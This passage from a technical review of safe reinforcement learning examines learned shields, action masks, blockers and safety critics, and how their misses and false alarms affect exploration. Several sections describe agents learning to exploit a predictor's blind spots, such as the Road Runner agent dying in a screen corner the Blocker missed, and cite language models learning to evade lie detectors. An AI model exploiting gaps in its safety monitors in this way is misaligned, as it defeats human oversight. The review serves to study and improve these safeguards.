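| Energy management | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, safeguarding the environment was clearly better on three tasks. With remedies, safeguarding the policy was better on three tasks, but it took roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The comparison also somewhat favours safeguarding the policy, because it uses the best of eight settings for the policy (two remedies with four weights each) and the best of only four for the environment. Safeguarding the environment therefore seems the sensible starting point.

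Markgraf and colleagues report less encouraging results for penalties than Krasowski and colleagues do. On the pendulum and energy tasks, every penalty weight tested made TD3 with a safeguarded environment perform worse. With A2C on the pendulum, a weight of 0.5 improved the average return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 improved it only to −156. Penalties did worst in the navigation task, where the best safe route runs close to obstacles. The average return with A2C on that task fell from −19 without a penalty to −56 with the largest penalty.

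The penalty in *CBF-RL* (2025) is zero if the filter leaves the action unchanged and approaches 1 as the correction grows. It can't overwhelm the task reward as a squared distance can, but it is nearly flat for very large corrections, so the agent again gets little guidance when its proposed action is far from safe.

These experiments used exact safe sets, but aliasing also occurs with a learned predictor if the system replaces many flagged actions with the same one. In the extreme case of a fixed fallback, such as always braking, all flagged actions in a state lead to the same outcome. The agent can then learn which proposals were nearly acceptable only from a penalty or a similar signal.

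### Masking and what the agent fails to learn

Masking avoids aliasing because the agent never proposes a flagged action. In *policy gradient* methods, which raise the scores of actions that led to high rewards, masking also makes the gradient zero for a flagged action's score. Huang and Ontañón give an example with four actions that each have a score of 1, and so a probability of 25%. If the agent picks the first action and gets a reward of 1, the gradient is +0.75 for that action's score and −0.25 for each of the others. If the third action is masked, the other three each have a probability of 33%, and the gradient is +0.67 for the first action, −0.33 for the second and fourth, and zero for the third.

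Huang and Ontañón prove that the update follows a correct policy gradient for the masked policy if it uses the same masked probabilities from which the agent chose. The proof works because, in each state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. When they sampled with the mask but updated without it, the policy changed much more abruptly between updates. On the largest map, the agent then needed 49% of the training period to master the task, compared with 18% when the update also used the mask. An implementation with a learned mask must store the mask with each step, because retraining the predictor may change it before the update.

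The zero gradient also prevents the agent from learning to avoid the masked action. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) notes that training lowers the score of a valid action that turns out badly, but not the score of an invalid one. If someone later removes the mask, the invalid action may therefore outrank valid ones that the agent has learned to avoid.

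Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask that blocked invalid actions, then tested them with and without it. With the mask, the agents earned a reward of 40 on every map. Without it, they earned 34, 26, 17 and 17 as the maps got larger, and on the largest map they tried to command a non-existent unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. Huang and Ontañón note that the agents without the mask still did far better on the larger maps than agents trained with penalties.

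Zabounidis and colleagues found that their best masked agent in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. Even in a simple corridor task, agents that scored 0.9 to 1.0 with the mask scored only 0.1 to 0.3 without it. If the forbidden actions are dangerous, removing the mask has the same effect as failing to flag any of them, so a system trained with a predictor should keep using it.

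Training without a mask can also cause problems, because the agent may learn to avoid an action even where it is valid. Going down a staircase is invalid almost everywhere in Craftax, so an unmasked agent learns to avoid it. Because the same network parameters control its choices in all states, the avoidance spreads to staircases the agent hasn't reached yet. The probability of descending at a staircase started at 2.3%, fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and stayed below 1% for over 100 million frames. The agent recovered and reached a final score of 43.9, close to the masked agent's, but only after much of the training had passed.

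Zabounidis and colleagues suggest training the agent with the true mask while also training a classifier to predict it, and then using the predicted mask. They gave more weight to classification errors that would change the agent's behaviour most. This agent scored 48.8 with true masks and 43.2 with predicted masks, a drop of 11%. The 2% drop they report compares the predicted-mask score with the unmasked agent's 43.9. With a more standard classification loss, the agent scored 45.0 with true masks and 21.2 with predicted ones.

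The better classifier was about 99% accurate. With 43 actions to classify at each step, a 1% error rate means a wrong label about every two or three steps.

### DQN-F and the frontier loss

Seurin and colleagues developed DQN-F for systems that already reject forbidden actions. It extends DQN (deep Q-network), a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, to address the problem described earlier, that Q-learning values a rejected action only slightly below the best one. If the best action is worth 0.80 and the discount factor is 0.99, the rejected action is worth 0.792. A harmless wrong turn takes one step to make and another to undo, so it is worth 0.99² × 0.80, or 0.784. Ordinary Q-learning therefore ranks the forbidden action above the wrong turn, and the differences are so small that errors in the network's estimates can easily hide them.

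DQN-F adds a second training loss, the *frontier loss*, which pushes a rejected action's value below that of every valid action in the same state. For a rejected action a⁻, it is

J = Q(s, a⁻) − min [Q(s, a) − m],

where the minimum is over the valid actions and m is a safety margin, set to 0.1. If the lowest-valued valid action is worth 0.70, the rejected one should be worth at most 0.60. The total loss is the usual DQN loss plus half the frontier loss. The published pseudo-code doesn't quite match the formula. It applies the loss only when the rejected action's value is more than m *above* the lowest valid one, so one of its signs is probably a misprint.

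The formula requires knowing which actions are valid in s, but the agent has usually tried only one of them there. A separate classifier, trained on past acceptances and rejections, predicts which others are valid. Unusually, DQN-F uses this predictor only to supply the set of actions with which to compare a rejected one, and never to block an action.

Seurin and colleagues tested DQN-F on two tasks:

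- In MiniGrid, a maze with coloured rooms, there were 15 actions, of which three worked in any given room. Over five random seeds (repeated runs with different random numbers), DQN reached the exit only 20% of the time. It typically learned the right commands for one room and kept trying forbidden ones in the others.
- In TextWorld, a text adventure with three rooms and 46 possible commands, DQN solved the game about half the time over nine seeds. In the other half it never found the reward.

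DQN-F tried fewer forbidden actions and succeeded more often in both.

The researchers say that the classifier performs poorly early in training but that this doesn't hurt DQN-F. They contrast their method with action elimination, where removing a valid action can do irreversible damage, whereas they "only nudge values". The claim is plausible, but mostly for a different reason. The frontier loss applies only to actions that the environment has actually rejected. If the classifier wrongly labels a valid action as forbidden, that action only drops out of the comparison, and nothing pushes its own value down. If it wrongly labels a forbidden action as valid, a rejected action may end up with a lower value than necessary, which does little harm.

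A nudge would do more harm if the predictor's flags triggered it. Suppose the best action is worth 0.90, the next best 0.89 and the worst valid one 0.88, and the predictor wrongly flags the best. The frontier loss pulls its value towards 0.78, while the DQN loss pulls it towards 0.90. If both are squared errors on the same steps, with the weights that Seurin and colleagues used, the value settles at (0.90 + 0.5 × 0.78) / 1.5, or 0.86. The agent then ranks both other actions above the best one, and takes the best one only when it explores at random. The agent can recover once the flag disappears, but until then the nudge works much like a ban.

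The experiments compare DQN-F with DQN, but not with a version of DQN-F that has a perfect classifier. They therefore show that the method helps despite early classifier errors, but not whether those errors reduce its performance.

### ADVICE, a learned shield that replaces actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) tests replacing flagged actions when the predictor starts with no knowledge of the task. Its method, ADVICE (adaptive shielding with a contrastive autoencoder), lets an agent act without protection for 1,000 episodes to collect examples. ADVICE labels steps unsafe if they lead directly to a crash and safe if they reach the goal or are the first step of an episode. It discards all other steps. This avoids many doubtful labels, but it also excludes most ordinary driving and the earlier mistakes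 that made a crash unavoidable.

ADVICE trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to turn each state-action pair into a short list of numbers. Training pulls pairs with the same label, safe or unsafe, together and pushes pairs with different labels apart. To judge a new action, ADVICE finds the five nearest labelled examples and flags the action unless at least K of them are safe. K starts at 4. It rises if the crash rate over the last three episodes is well above the rate over the last 25, and falls if the recent rate is well below.

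When the predictor flags an action, ADVICE tests a grid of alternatives and executes the unflagged one with the highest Q-value. The agent then learns from the executed action, which works with DDPG because DDPG is off-policy.

Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE on a simulated car that had to reach goals, press buttons or drive in circles without hitting obstacles. Over five runs per task, it committed about half as many safety violations as leading alternatives. It often earned less reward because it took longer routes around obstacles, though it reached the goal about as often. When they doubled the time limit to 2,000 steps, its reward was close to that of the other methods. A higher K led to fewer violations but slightly less reward.

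The main charts start after the 1,000 unprotected episodes. Bethell and colleagues report that ADVICE still ended up with fewer violations than a rival method that applied its constraints from the first episode. Training without protection for that long is reasonable in simulation, but few people could do it with a real car that might crash. Activating the shield earlier reduced the number of crashes before activation but made the shield less effective afterwards.

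Searching for a substitute also gives the predictor more chances to miss an unsafe action. If ten of the alternatives are unsafe and the predictor misses each independently with a probability of 10%, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. ADVICE then picks the passing action with the highest Q-value, which may well be a dangerous shortcut. If no alternative passes, it executes the flagged action. Bethell and colleagues argue that the agent's own choice is the best option left at that point, but if an action is known to be safe, such as braking in a car, it would be better to take that action.

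## What missed unsafe actions do to exploration

No response to flags can stop an unsafe action that the predictor doesn't flag. The number of accidents to expect during training therefore depends on how often the agent proposes unsafe actions and what share of them the predictor misses:

expected accidents = steps × attempt rate × miss rate.

The *attempt rate* is the fraction of steps on which the agent proposes an unsafe action, whether or not the system blocks it. In the formula, every miss counts as an accident, and the fallback is assumed never to cause one.

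Suppose an agent trains for 100 million steps and attempts an unsafe action once in 100,000 steps. This is roughly the rate that Saunders and colleagues measured in Pong once their agent had learned to avoid the forbidden strip. The agent then makes 1,000 attempts, with these results:

| Miss rate | Expected accidents | Chance of no accident, if misses are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | Practically zero |
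| 1% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

If a predictor misses 0.1% of unsafe actions and the agent attempts 1,000 of them, the chance that the predictor catches them all is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. An accident is therefore more likely than not. For a 95% chance of no accident over the same number of attempts, the predictor can miss only about one unsafe action in 20,000.

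The attempt rate matters just as much, and it is highest at the start of training. The fresh Pong agent tried to enter the strip about once in 166 observations. At that rate, the first 200,000 steps would contain about 1,200 attempts, more than the other 99.8 million steps combined. Many of the attempts that an early predictor must catch therefore occur in the first 0.2% of training.

### Why misses are not independent

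The last column of the table treats each attempt as independent, but a trained classifier normally gives the same score whenever it receives the same state and action. If it misses an unsafe action, it will miss that action every time the agent repeats it in that state, and probably in similar states too.

Clustering by itself doesn't change the expected number of accidents. If all 1,000 attempts happen in one situation, and the predictor has a 0.1% chance of failing to recognise the danger there, the expected number is still one. But the chance of having no accidents is now 99.9%, and in the remaining 0.1% of cases there are 1,000.

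The expected number of accidents changes because the agent learns. Suppose unsafe attempts come in 1,000 equally common kinds and the predictor flags all but one kind, so its miss rate is 0.1%. Suppose also that the missed kind earns more reward than anything else the agent has tried. The agent learns to do it once in every run of 1,000 steps, which causes 100,000 accidents over the 100 million steps. The attempt rate rises from one in 100,000 steps to about one in 1,000, and the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 99%, although the predictor has not changed. Held-out data from before the agent's behavior changed would still give a miss rate of 0.1%, which is one way a predictor can have high recall on held-out data and still fail to prevent accidents.

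Learning therefore leads the agent toward unsafe actions that the predictor misses, even if it has no information about the predictor. The agent tries actions at random, and an action that the predictor flags brings only the fallback's outcome, often with a penalty, so the agent takes it less often. It takes an unsafe action more often if the predictor misses it and the action earns reward.

A missed unsafe action that earns no reward is much less of a problem, because its estimated value falls and the agent tends to stop trying it. If somebody records the accident as unsafe, it can also be used to retrain the predictor. Lipton and colleagues automate this by updating their fear model after every step. A rewarded accident can be used the same way, but the agent may have repeated it thousands of times before anyone retrains the predictor.

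Lipton and colleagues also include this problem in their mathematical analysis. Their guarantee limits the fear model's error on the states that the *previous* policy visited, because the training data came from there. The error that matters is the one on the states that the *new* policy visits, and it can be larger:

error on new visits ≤ error on old visits + Σ |ω_new(s) − ω_old(s)|,

where ω(s) is the share of its time that a policy spends in state s, and the sum runs over all states. If the agent moves 5% of its time to states it never visited before, the sum is 10%, because the old states lose 5% and the new ones gain 5%. A model that was wrong on 0.1% of the old visits could then be wrong on up to 10.1% of the new ones. (The true limit here is 5.1%, since only the new visits can add errors.) The analysis expects these shifts to shrink as training goes on. That is reasonable for an agent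 that is settling down, but not for one that discovers a profitable accident late in training.

### The human-intervention experiments

Saunders and colleagues observed such a discovery in one of their three Atari games. They wanted an agent to learn each game without a single catastrophe. The catastrophes were entering the forbidden strip in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

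The human blocked actions for the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down, and the agent also received a penalty for each blocked action. A classifier trained on the human's decisions, called the Blocker, then took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal game speed.

They compared this with two other arrangements. Agents with no supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Other agents started with the same human supervision, but afterwards received only penalties, and nothing blocked their actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in a whole game, so a catastrophe could never be worth it. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

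With the Blocker, the agents played Pong and Space Invaders well and had no catastrophes. They seemed to improve faster than the agents that received only penalties. So blocking doesn't have to slow learning, at least when agents don't need the forbidden actions to win.

The Pong Blocker also blocked every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues tested it on agents that had played no part in its training. These included agents with different network designs, one that used a different learning algorithm, and one that had previously earned rewards for entering the strip. The last agent shows that a strong tendency to attempt the forbidden action isn't enough to defeat a predictor unless the predictor also has a blind spot. The Blocker probably had none, because the strip is always in the same place and looks the same.

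Road Runner was harder because dying can raise the agent's score. The player runs from a coyote and loses a life if it catches up, which is easy to avoid on the first level. But reinforcement learning agents often learn to die at a particular moment so that they repeat part of that level. They score more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for most of the run. After about 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers presume that the Blocker missed these deaths because that part of the screen looks different from the rest. An even earlier version had also failed, because of different exploits.

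The death rate had already spiked a few times before frame 16 million, but those spikes coincided with low reward and passed, as the argument about unrewarded misses predicts. Within a single run, then, some of the unsafe actions that the Blocker failed to catch were harmless, while one such gap was disastrous.

The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames of training data for labelling mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the Blocker. The results were:

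| Road Runner agent | Deaths per frame | Frames per death |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 0.005 | 200 |
| Early Blocker | 0.002 | 500 |
| Blocker after label correction | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

Twenty minutes of work produced a 20-fold reduction, which suggests checking labels before trying anything more elaborate. It is risky to expect the same gain elsewhere, though, because the researchers corrected the labels and retrained at the same time. Some of the gain may come from retraining alone, which could have moved the blind spot to states the agent didn't visit. The early Blocker's 0.002 is also an average over a good period and a terrible one, and if the run had stopped at 15 million frames, the early Blocker would have appeared to work.

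The corrected Blocker was also far from safe. At one death per 10,000 frames, 100 million frames would bring 10,000 deaths.

### Why the attempts never stop

The penalised Pong agents kept entering the strip despite enormous penalties, which suggests that agents do not eventually learn to avoid catastrophes by themselves and that the predictor may still be needed. Saunders and colleagues considered two explanations. One was that the agent chose its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, and so occasionally picked a bad one. The other was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it has learned because later training overwrites it.

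To find out, they took the Pong agent with the Blocker and counted how often it attempted a catastrophe. They switched off the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action, and switched off learning by setting the learning rate to zero. The table gives attempts per episode:

| How the agent chooses | Learning continues | Learning rate zero |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
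| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

While learning continued, the agent without randomness made more attempts at catastrophic actions than the random agent, which suggests that randomness was not the main cause. The agent without randomness probably made more because it takes a catastrophic action every time training temporarily ranks that action highest. Stopping learning cut the attempts by three quarters for the random agent and eliminated them for the other, so most of the attempts came from forgetting. Long after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability that its policy gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

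Lipton and colleagues explain that a careful agent's replay buffer gradually loses its dangerous states, and that even if the agent keeps all its experience, those states become a vanishingly small part of it. Nothing then stops the network's values for those states from drifting. An agent that stores its Q-values in a table doesn't have this problem, because changing one entry doesn't change the others.

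Their hill game was designed to show this. The reward at each step is the player's height, and the hill slopes up to the right until it ends in a drop that the player must avoid. A standard DQN soon learns to turn back before the edge. With further training, however, it starts moving right from every position, and falls. Agents with a fear model, which learns from a separate danger buffer, stopped falling within 14 runs.

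A blocker that gives penalties provides similar protection. The penalty for each blocked attempt reminds the agent that the action is bad, without the accident that an unprotected agent would need. But the agent's good behaviour then depends partly on the blocker, and removing it turns the remaining attempts into accidents.

One could freeze the policy and remove the predictor, since the frozen agent attempted no unsafe actions in the test when it always took its most probable action. But the safety of doing this depends on when the policy is frozen, and the test is weak evidence about states that didn't come up in it. An agent needs the predictor for as long as it keeps learning.

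In work from the last two years, agents in other tasks also kept reaching unsafe states. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unprotected agent in a grid world with slippery floors and lava reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports that unprotected agents still reached unsafe states after training in all but one of its environments. These experiments don't separate forgetting from other causes, such as random exploration or a reward that makes some risk worthwhile.

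*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) tested forgetting more directly. An agent learned to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, trained further on a lake with the holes elsewhere, and was then tested on the first lake again. It chose a safe move in 88% of the states where an unsafe move was possible, but only 10% of its runs were safe. A standard method against forgetting, which discourages changes to the network parameters that mattered most for the earlier task, raised these figures to 94% and 60%. In a second game, where agents collected apples and avoided poisoned ones, they chose safely in 93% of such states and every run was safe. Unsafe choices in a small share of states made nearly all the runs unsafe in one game and none in the other, depending on whether the agent's route passed through those states. These are a policy's errors, but the effect of a predictor's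 misses depends on the agent's route in the same way.

Anisimov and colleagues solve the problem by restricting training to a region of parameter values in which every policy provably chooses safe actions in all of these states. Their agents stayed safe on the first lake in every run and still learned the second. However, the method needs a complete list of unsafe state-action pairs, and anyone with that list could block those actions instead. They chose not to because blocking may hide forgetting rather than prevent it. That is a fair objection to judging a protected agent only by its accidents, since an agent that has forgotten everything about safety has no accidents as long as the predictor catches its unsafe attempts.

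### Exploited errors in newer safety models

Many newer systems replace the classifier with a *safety critic*, which estimates the long-run probability of failure after an action and learns by the same kind of updates as a value function. A cost critic is similar, but estimates the total future cost of unsafe behaviour. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that cost critics tend to underestimate this cost, which makes actions look safer than they are.

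The critic underestimates future cost because its updates assume that the agent will next take the action with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, which averages 9. With ten actions, it is almost always 8. The individual errors average zero, but taking the minimum favors underestimates, and further updates pass these back to earlier states. An agent looking for reward then heads for dangerous states that appear safe.

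Gao and colleagues compared cost critics' estimates with the actual costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes, for two standard algorithms and found that the critics consistently underestimated. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that this matters more for costs than for rewards because a cost critic has to be right about whether the cost exceeds a limit, while a reward critic only has to rank the actions correctly. Its remedy is to train several cost critics and use a cautious upper estimate, which rules out some policies that would have stayed within the limit.

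Gao and colleagues instead raise the estimate only near known dangers. Their method keeps a memory of unsafe states and compares each new state with the ten most similar ones. Each of these contributes

ξ / (distance² + ξ),

where ξ is 0.001, so the contribution is 1 for an identical state and close to 0 for a very different one. The square root of the total, after scaling, becomes an extra cost. The weight on this extra cost falls if the critic starts to overestimate.

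On eight simulated driving and running tasks, with six training runs each, this method exceeded the safety limits less than the alternatives did and earned similar rewards. Adding a fixed amount to every cost estimate worked less well, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, so raising all the estimates isn't a good substitute for identifying which states are dangerous. However, a violation here means exceeding a cost budget, normally 25, so the agent can take quite a few unsafe actions without a violation. The memory is also empty until the agent has been in an unsafe state, although the researchers suggest filling it from existing data where entering such a state would be too damaging.

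Robots that learn from a classifier instead of a hand-written reward were already known to exploit the classifier's errors. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), the classifier judges from camera images whether the robot has succeeded, for example in putting a book on a shelf. If its training examples don't cover enough of the possible failures, the robot learns to reach odd positions that the classifier mistakes for success. The researchers therefore asked a person, at regular intervals, to label the recent state with the highest success score. This worked better than choosing the states about which the classifier was least certain, because the robot exploits high-confidence errors. The method needed only 25 to 75 labels per run on real robots.

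The same reasoning suggests that someone with limited time to label an agent's behaviour should check unflagged actions that have recently become frequent and earn high reward. In Road Runner, anyone watching the agent's best-scoring runs would have seen the trick in the corner immediately. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that a detector's miss rate and the amount of exploration also help determine whether language models become honest or learn to evade the detector.

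Another approach is to treat unfamiliar situations as unsafe, since blind spots are most likely there. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) compares a plain learned filter with one that also takes its own uncertainty into account. With a controller trained by reinforcement learning, 41% of runs failed without a filter, 30% with the plain filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. The uncertainty-aware filter also intervened much more often, on 38% of actions instead of 7%. With a controller that imitated safe demonstrations, 51% of runs failed with the plain filter and 44% without a filter. That difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't support using the plain filter.

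A simulator allows a stricter check. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, the approximate filter accepts an action if a learned value function rates it as safe, and it let some violations through. The valid filter simulates the action, followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepts it only if the simulated car reaches a known safe state, such as standing still. It let no violations through. If the simulation is accurate, the filter makes no misjudgements for an agent to exploit. But this requires an accurate simulator at every step, and in many real tasks people train a predictor because they have no such simulator.

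Several recent systems also assume that the filter must stay in place after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same learned filter in training and deployment, so that the robot's policy learns to work with it and avoid unnecessary overrides. The same process led to the deaths in Road Runner. In both cases, the agent settles on high-reward behaviour that the filter allows, so safety depends on which unsafe actions the filter misses.

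*FAITH* addresses forgetting in the safety critic by keeping old unsafe and nearly unsafe steps in a large replay buffer as the policy changes. It also sometimes lets a backup policy act so that the critic has data on cautious behaviour. On a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk without hitting protected areas, the method reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward that the robot earned without a filter. The paper describes the critic's output as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate. If the safety rate is a share of runs, about 50 in every 100,000 runs would be unsafe, even if the policy never learned to exploit the critic's errors.

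## What false alarms do to exploration

When a predictor misses an unsafe action, the resulting accident reveals the mistake and can be used for retraining. After a false alarm, the system blocks the action and uses the fallback instead, so nobody finds out that the action was harmless.

### Why a false alarm can last indefinitely

Suppose the decision threshold is 0.5 and a predictor gives a score of 0.62 to opening a door that is actually safe. The agent tries to open the door 500 times, and the system blocks every attempt. The effect of retraining depends on what the designers do with those attempts. If they leave the attempts out, the training data still contain nothing about the door, and the new score depends on whatever similar actions the predictor has seen. If they label blocked actions as unsafe, the new predictor learns from 500 examples that opening the door is dangerous, and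 the score may rise to 0.99. Tests that use the same labels won't reveal the error, because they count all 500 flags as correct.

Learning theorists call this kind of feedback apple tasting. A learner gets apples one at a time and tastes or discards each one. It makes a mistake when it tastes a rotten apple (a miss) or discards a good one (a false alarm), but it finds out whether an apple was rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) studies how many mistakes the best learner must expect over T apples when one of its candidate rules is exactly right. The paper proves that this number stays constant, grows like √T or grows like T. With full feedback, the √T case doesn't occur.

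Their examples show which situations are hard. If every kind of apple is good except one, the learner can taste everything until it meets the rotten kind, so it makes at most one mistake. If every kind is rotten except one, a learner with full feedback also makes at most one mistake, but an apple taster's mistakes over T apples grow like √T, because it can find the good kind only by tasting apples it expects to be rotten. For 10,000 apples, an upper bound that Raman and colleagues quote from earlier work is 200 mistakes. The theory counts tasting a rotten apple and rejecting a good one as equal mistakes, which is too lenient for safety because some of the 200 would be accidents.

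Safety critics can also learn false alarms from what the agent did after an action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to be Safe* that if the data include a reckless policy from the start of training, even a cautious action can look unsafe because reckless ones followed it. They therefore train their critic on runs in which it has already filtered the actions, so that cautious actions are followed by other cautious ones. During pre-training, when they tolerate failures, they also favour actions with an estimated risk just below the limit, to locate the boundary. The agent still avoids actions above the limit, so the critic corrects false alarms about them only as far as it generalises from the permitted actions.

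### A path that needs twenty actions

Suppose an agent can reach a goal only by taking 20 particular actions, and the predictor wrongly flags each one with 5% probability, independently of the others. The chance that it flags none of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A trained classifier's errors are fixed, so in the other 64% of cases the agent cannot reach the goal, however long it trains, until someone changes the predictor.

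If the errors were redrawn at every visit, they would only slow the agent down. When a block leaves the agent where it is, each action takes 1/0.95 tries on average, so the path takes about 21 steps instead of 20. Even if every block sent the agent back to the start, 36% of attempts would succeed, and ten attempts would give the agent a 99% chance of reaching the goal at least once. The false-alarm rate is 5% whether or not the errors are redrawn, so that rate alone doesn't determine whether the agent can reach the goal.

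Longer paths require much lower false-alarm rates. With fixed errors and a 5% false-alarm rate, a path of 100 actions has only a 0.6% chance of being open. For a path of 20 actions to have a 95% chance of being open, the false-alarm rate must be about 0.26% or lower.

Other ways to reach the goal improve the odds, but by very different amounts:

| Ways to reach the goal | Chance that at least one is open |
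|---|---|
| One path of 20 actions | 36% |
| Two separate paths of 20 actions | 59% |
| Two paths that share their first 10 actions | 50% |
| One path, with an alternative action at every step | 95% |

A second path helps only moderately, because it is as likely to be closed as the first. Small detours help far more, because the predictor then has to flag both actions at the same step to stop the agent. A second path can also hide the fact that the first is closed. If the first path takes 20 actions and the second takes 30, there is a 14% chance that only the second is open. The agent then reaches the goal every time, so nobody has an obvious reason to look for a shorter path.

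Srinivasan and colleagues tested a task with a real danger and a second route that avoided it. A simulated agent with slightly random movements could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long way round. It crossed the bridge when the risk limit was 20% and went round when the limit was 5%. Without the long route, the stricter limit would probably have kept the agent from reaching the goal instead of just delaying it.

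These calculations assume independent errors, but false alarms probably cluster, as misses do. If the predictor wrongly flagged the whole path 5% of the time and none of it otherwise, the path would be open 95% of the time. But the clusters are likely to lie in unfamiliar states, the ones an exploring agent needs to visit. Ju and colleagues observed this in a version of their safety critic that scores only states. Under changed conditions, it overestimated the danger when its uncertainty spiked, and the safety layer then corrected actions unnecessarily.

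### Intrinsic fear and its two theorems

Lipton and colleagues' intrinsic fear method never blocks an action. Its fear model estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the fear radius, and a false alarm from this model makes a path less attractive but leaves it open.

Q-learning moves each Q-value towards a target, which is the reward plus the value of the best next action. Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty from it:

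target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where s′ is the next state and λ is the *fear factor*. (The published formula leaves out the discount factor.) Suppose the reward is 0, the best next action is worth 0.8 and λ is 0.5. If F is 0.2, the target is 0.7, but a false alarm with F at 0.9 lowers it to 0.35. After an actual catastrophe, the target is r − λ.

The fear factor λ rises linearly from zero to its full value, which it reached after 1,000 steps in the hill game, where that value was 40. Lipton and colleagues found that this phase-in makes training more stable. It should also limit the effect of false alarms while the fear model has seen few examples. Their pseudo-code applies the phase-in only to the penalty for an actual catastrophe and uses the full λ everywhere else, which contradicts the text and is probably a mistake.

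Agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than standard DQN agents on three Atari games, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. The largest gain was in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. The standard agent earned nothing there in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with the fear model learned quickly. In Seaquest, intrinsic fear raised the reward but left the death rate about the same. The penalties evidently didn't stop these agents from exploring.

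Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the share of its time that the best policy spends in the danger zone. By Theorem 1, an agent that learns the best policy for the penalised rewards earns at most λε less per step, on average, than the best policy. Penalties would lower the best policy's average reward by at most λε, and the learned policy's penalised reward is at least as high as what remains. The learned policy's real reward is at least as high as its penalised reward, because penalties only lower rewards. This argument holds whether or not the penalised states are dangerous, so the same limit applies to false alarms if ε is the share of time that the best policy spends in flagged states.

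In the earlier 20-action example, the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of the path and then starts over, so it averages 0.05 per step. If the fear model assigns a danger probability of 1 to one harmless state on the path and λ is 0.5, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 per step, half the average reward. The agent actually loses nothing, because the reward of 1 still exceeds the penalty of 0.5. It gives up the path only if the penalties add up to more than 1. With λ above 1, a single false alarm therefore deters the agent as effectively as a ban, and the path has a 36% chance of remaining usable. That chance rises to 92% when λ is 0.4, because the path is still worthwhile with up to two false alarms.

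With a fear factor of 40, as in the hill game, the theorem guarantees nothing once ε exceeds 2.5%, because the permitted loss is then larger than the highest possible reward. It also guarantees little in tasks where the best policy must operate close to danger. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave, but causes a catastrophe if it goes just past the best one. The robot would spend much of its time in the danger zone, and a wider fear radius would increase that time.

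**Theorem 2** deals with a fear model learned from N examples. It limits how much return the agent loses, on average, because of the model's errors. If the agent plans with the true discount factor, the limit is proportional to

λ × (V + log(1/δ)) / N,

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of examples that models in the class can label in every possible combination. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves the limit. Planning with a smaller discount factor reduces the effect of the model's errors but adds a separate loss, because the agent then gives too little weight to later rewards.

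This guarantee is weak in practice because its constants are large. The proven upper bound on the fear model's error rate is 3,200 × (V + log(1/δ)) / N, where N is the number of examples. With V at 1,000 and δ at 5%, the bound falls below 100% only after about 3.2 million examples and reaches 1% at about 320 million.

The proof also has a more basic problem. It applies this limit to the states that the new policy visits, but the examples come from earlier policies. Lipton and colleagues add the correction described earlier to account for this, but it doesn't depend directly on N, so more examples alone cannot reduce the loss to zero.

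*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a filter that keeps a safety margin to allow for errors in its model of the system. With the margin fixed, coverage ranged from 0.3% to 95% depending on the trained policy. The paper also withdraws theorems from its earlier versions because they assumed that calibration and deployment data were interchangeable.

Even the corrected version of Theorem 2 fails for false alarms. An example is a row of three safe squares: a start, a corridor and a goal. The fear model flags the corridor as dangerous, and the penalty is larger than the reward at the goal, so the agent stays at the start. If the previous policy did the same, all N examples come from the start, where the fear model is correct. Its error is then zero on both the old and new visits, and the visits haven't changed. The bound therefore approaches zero as N grows,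 even though the agent loses the whole reward.

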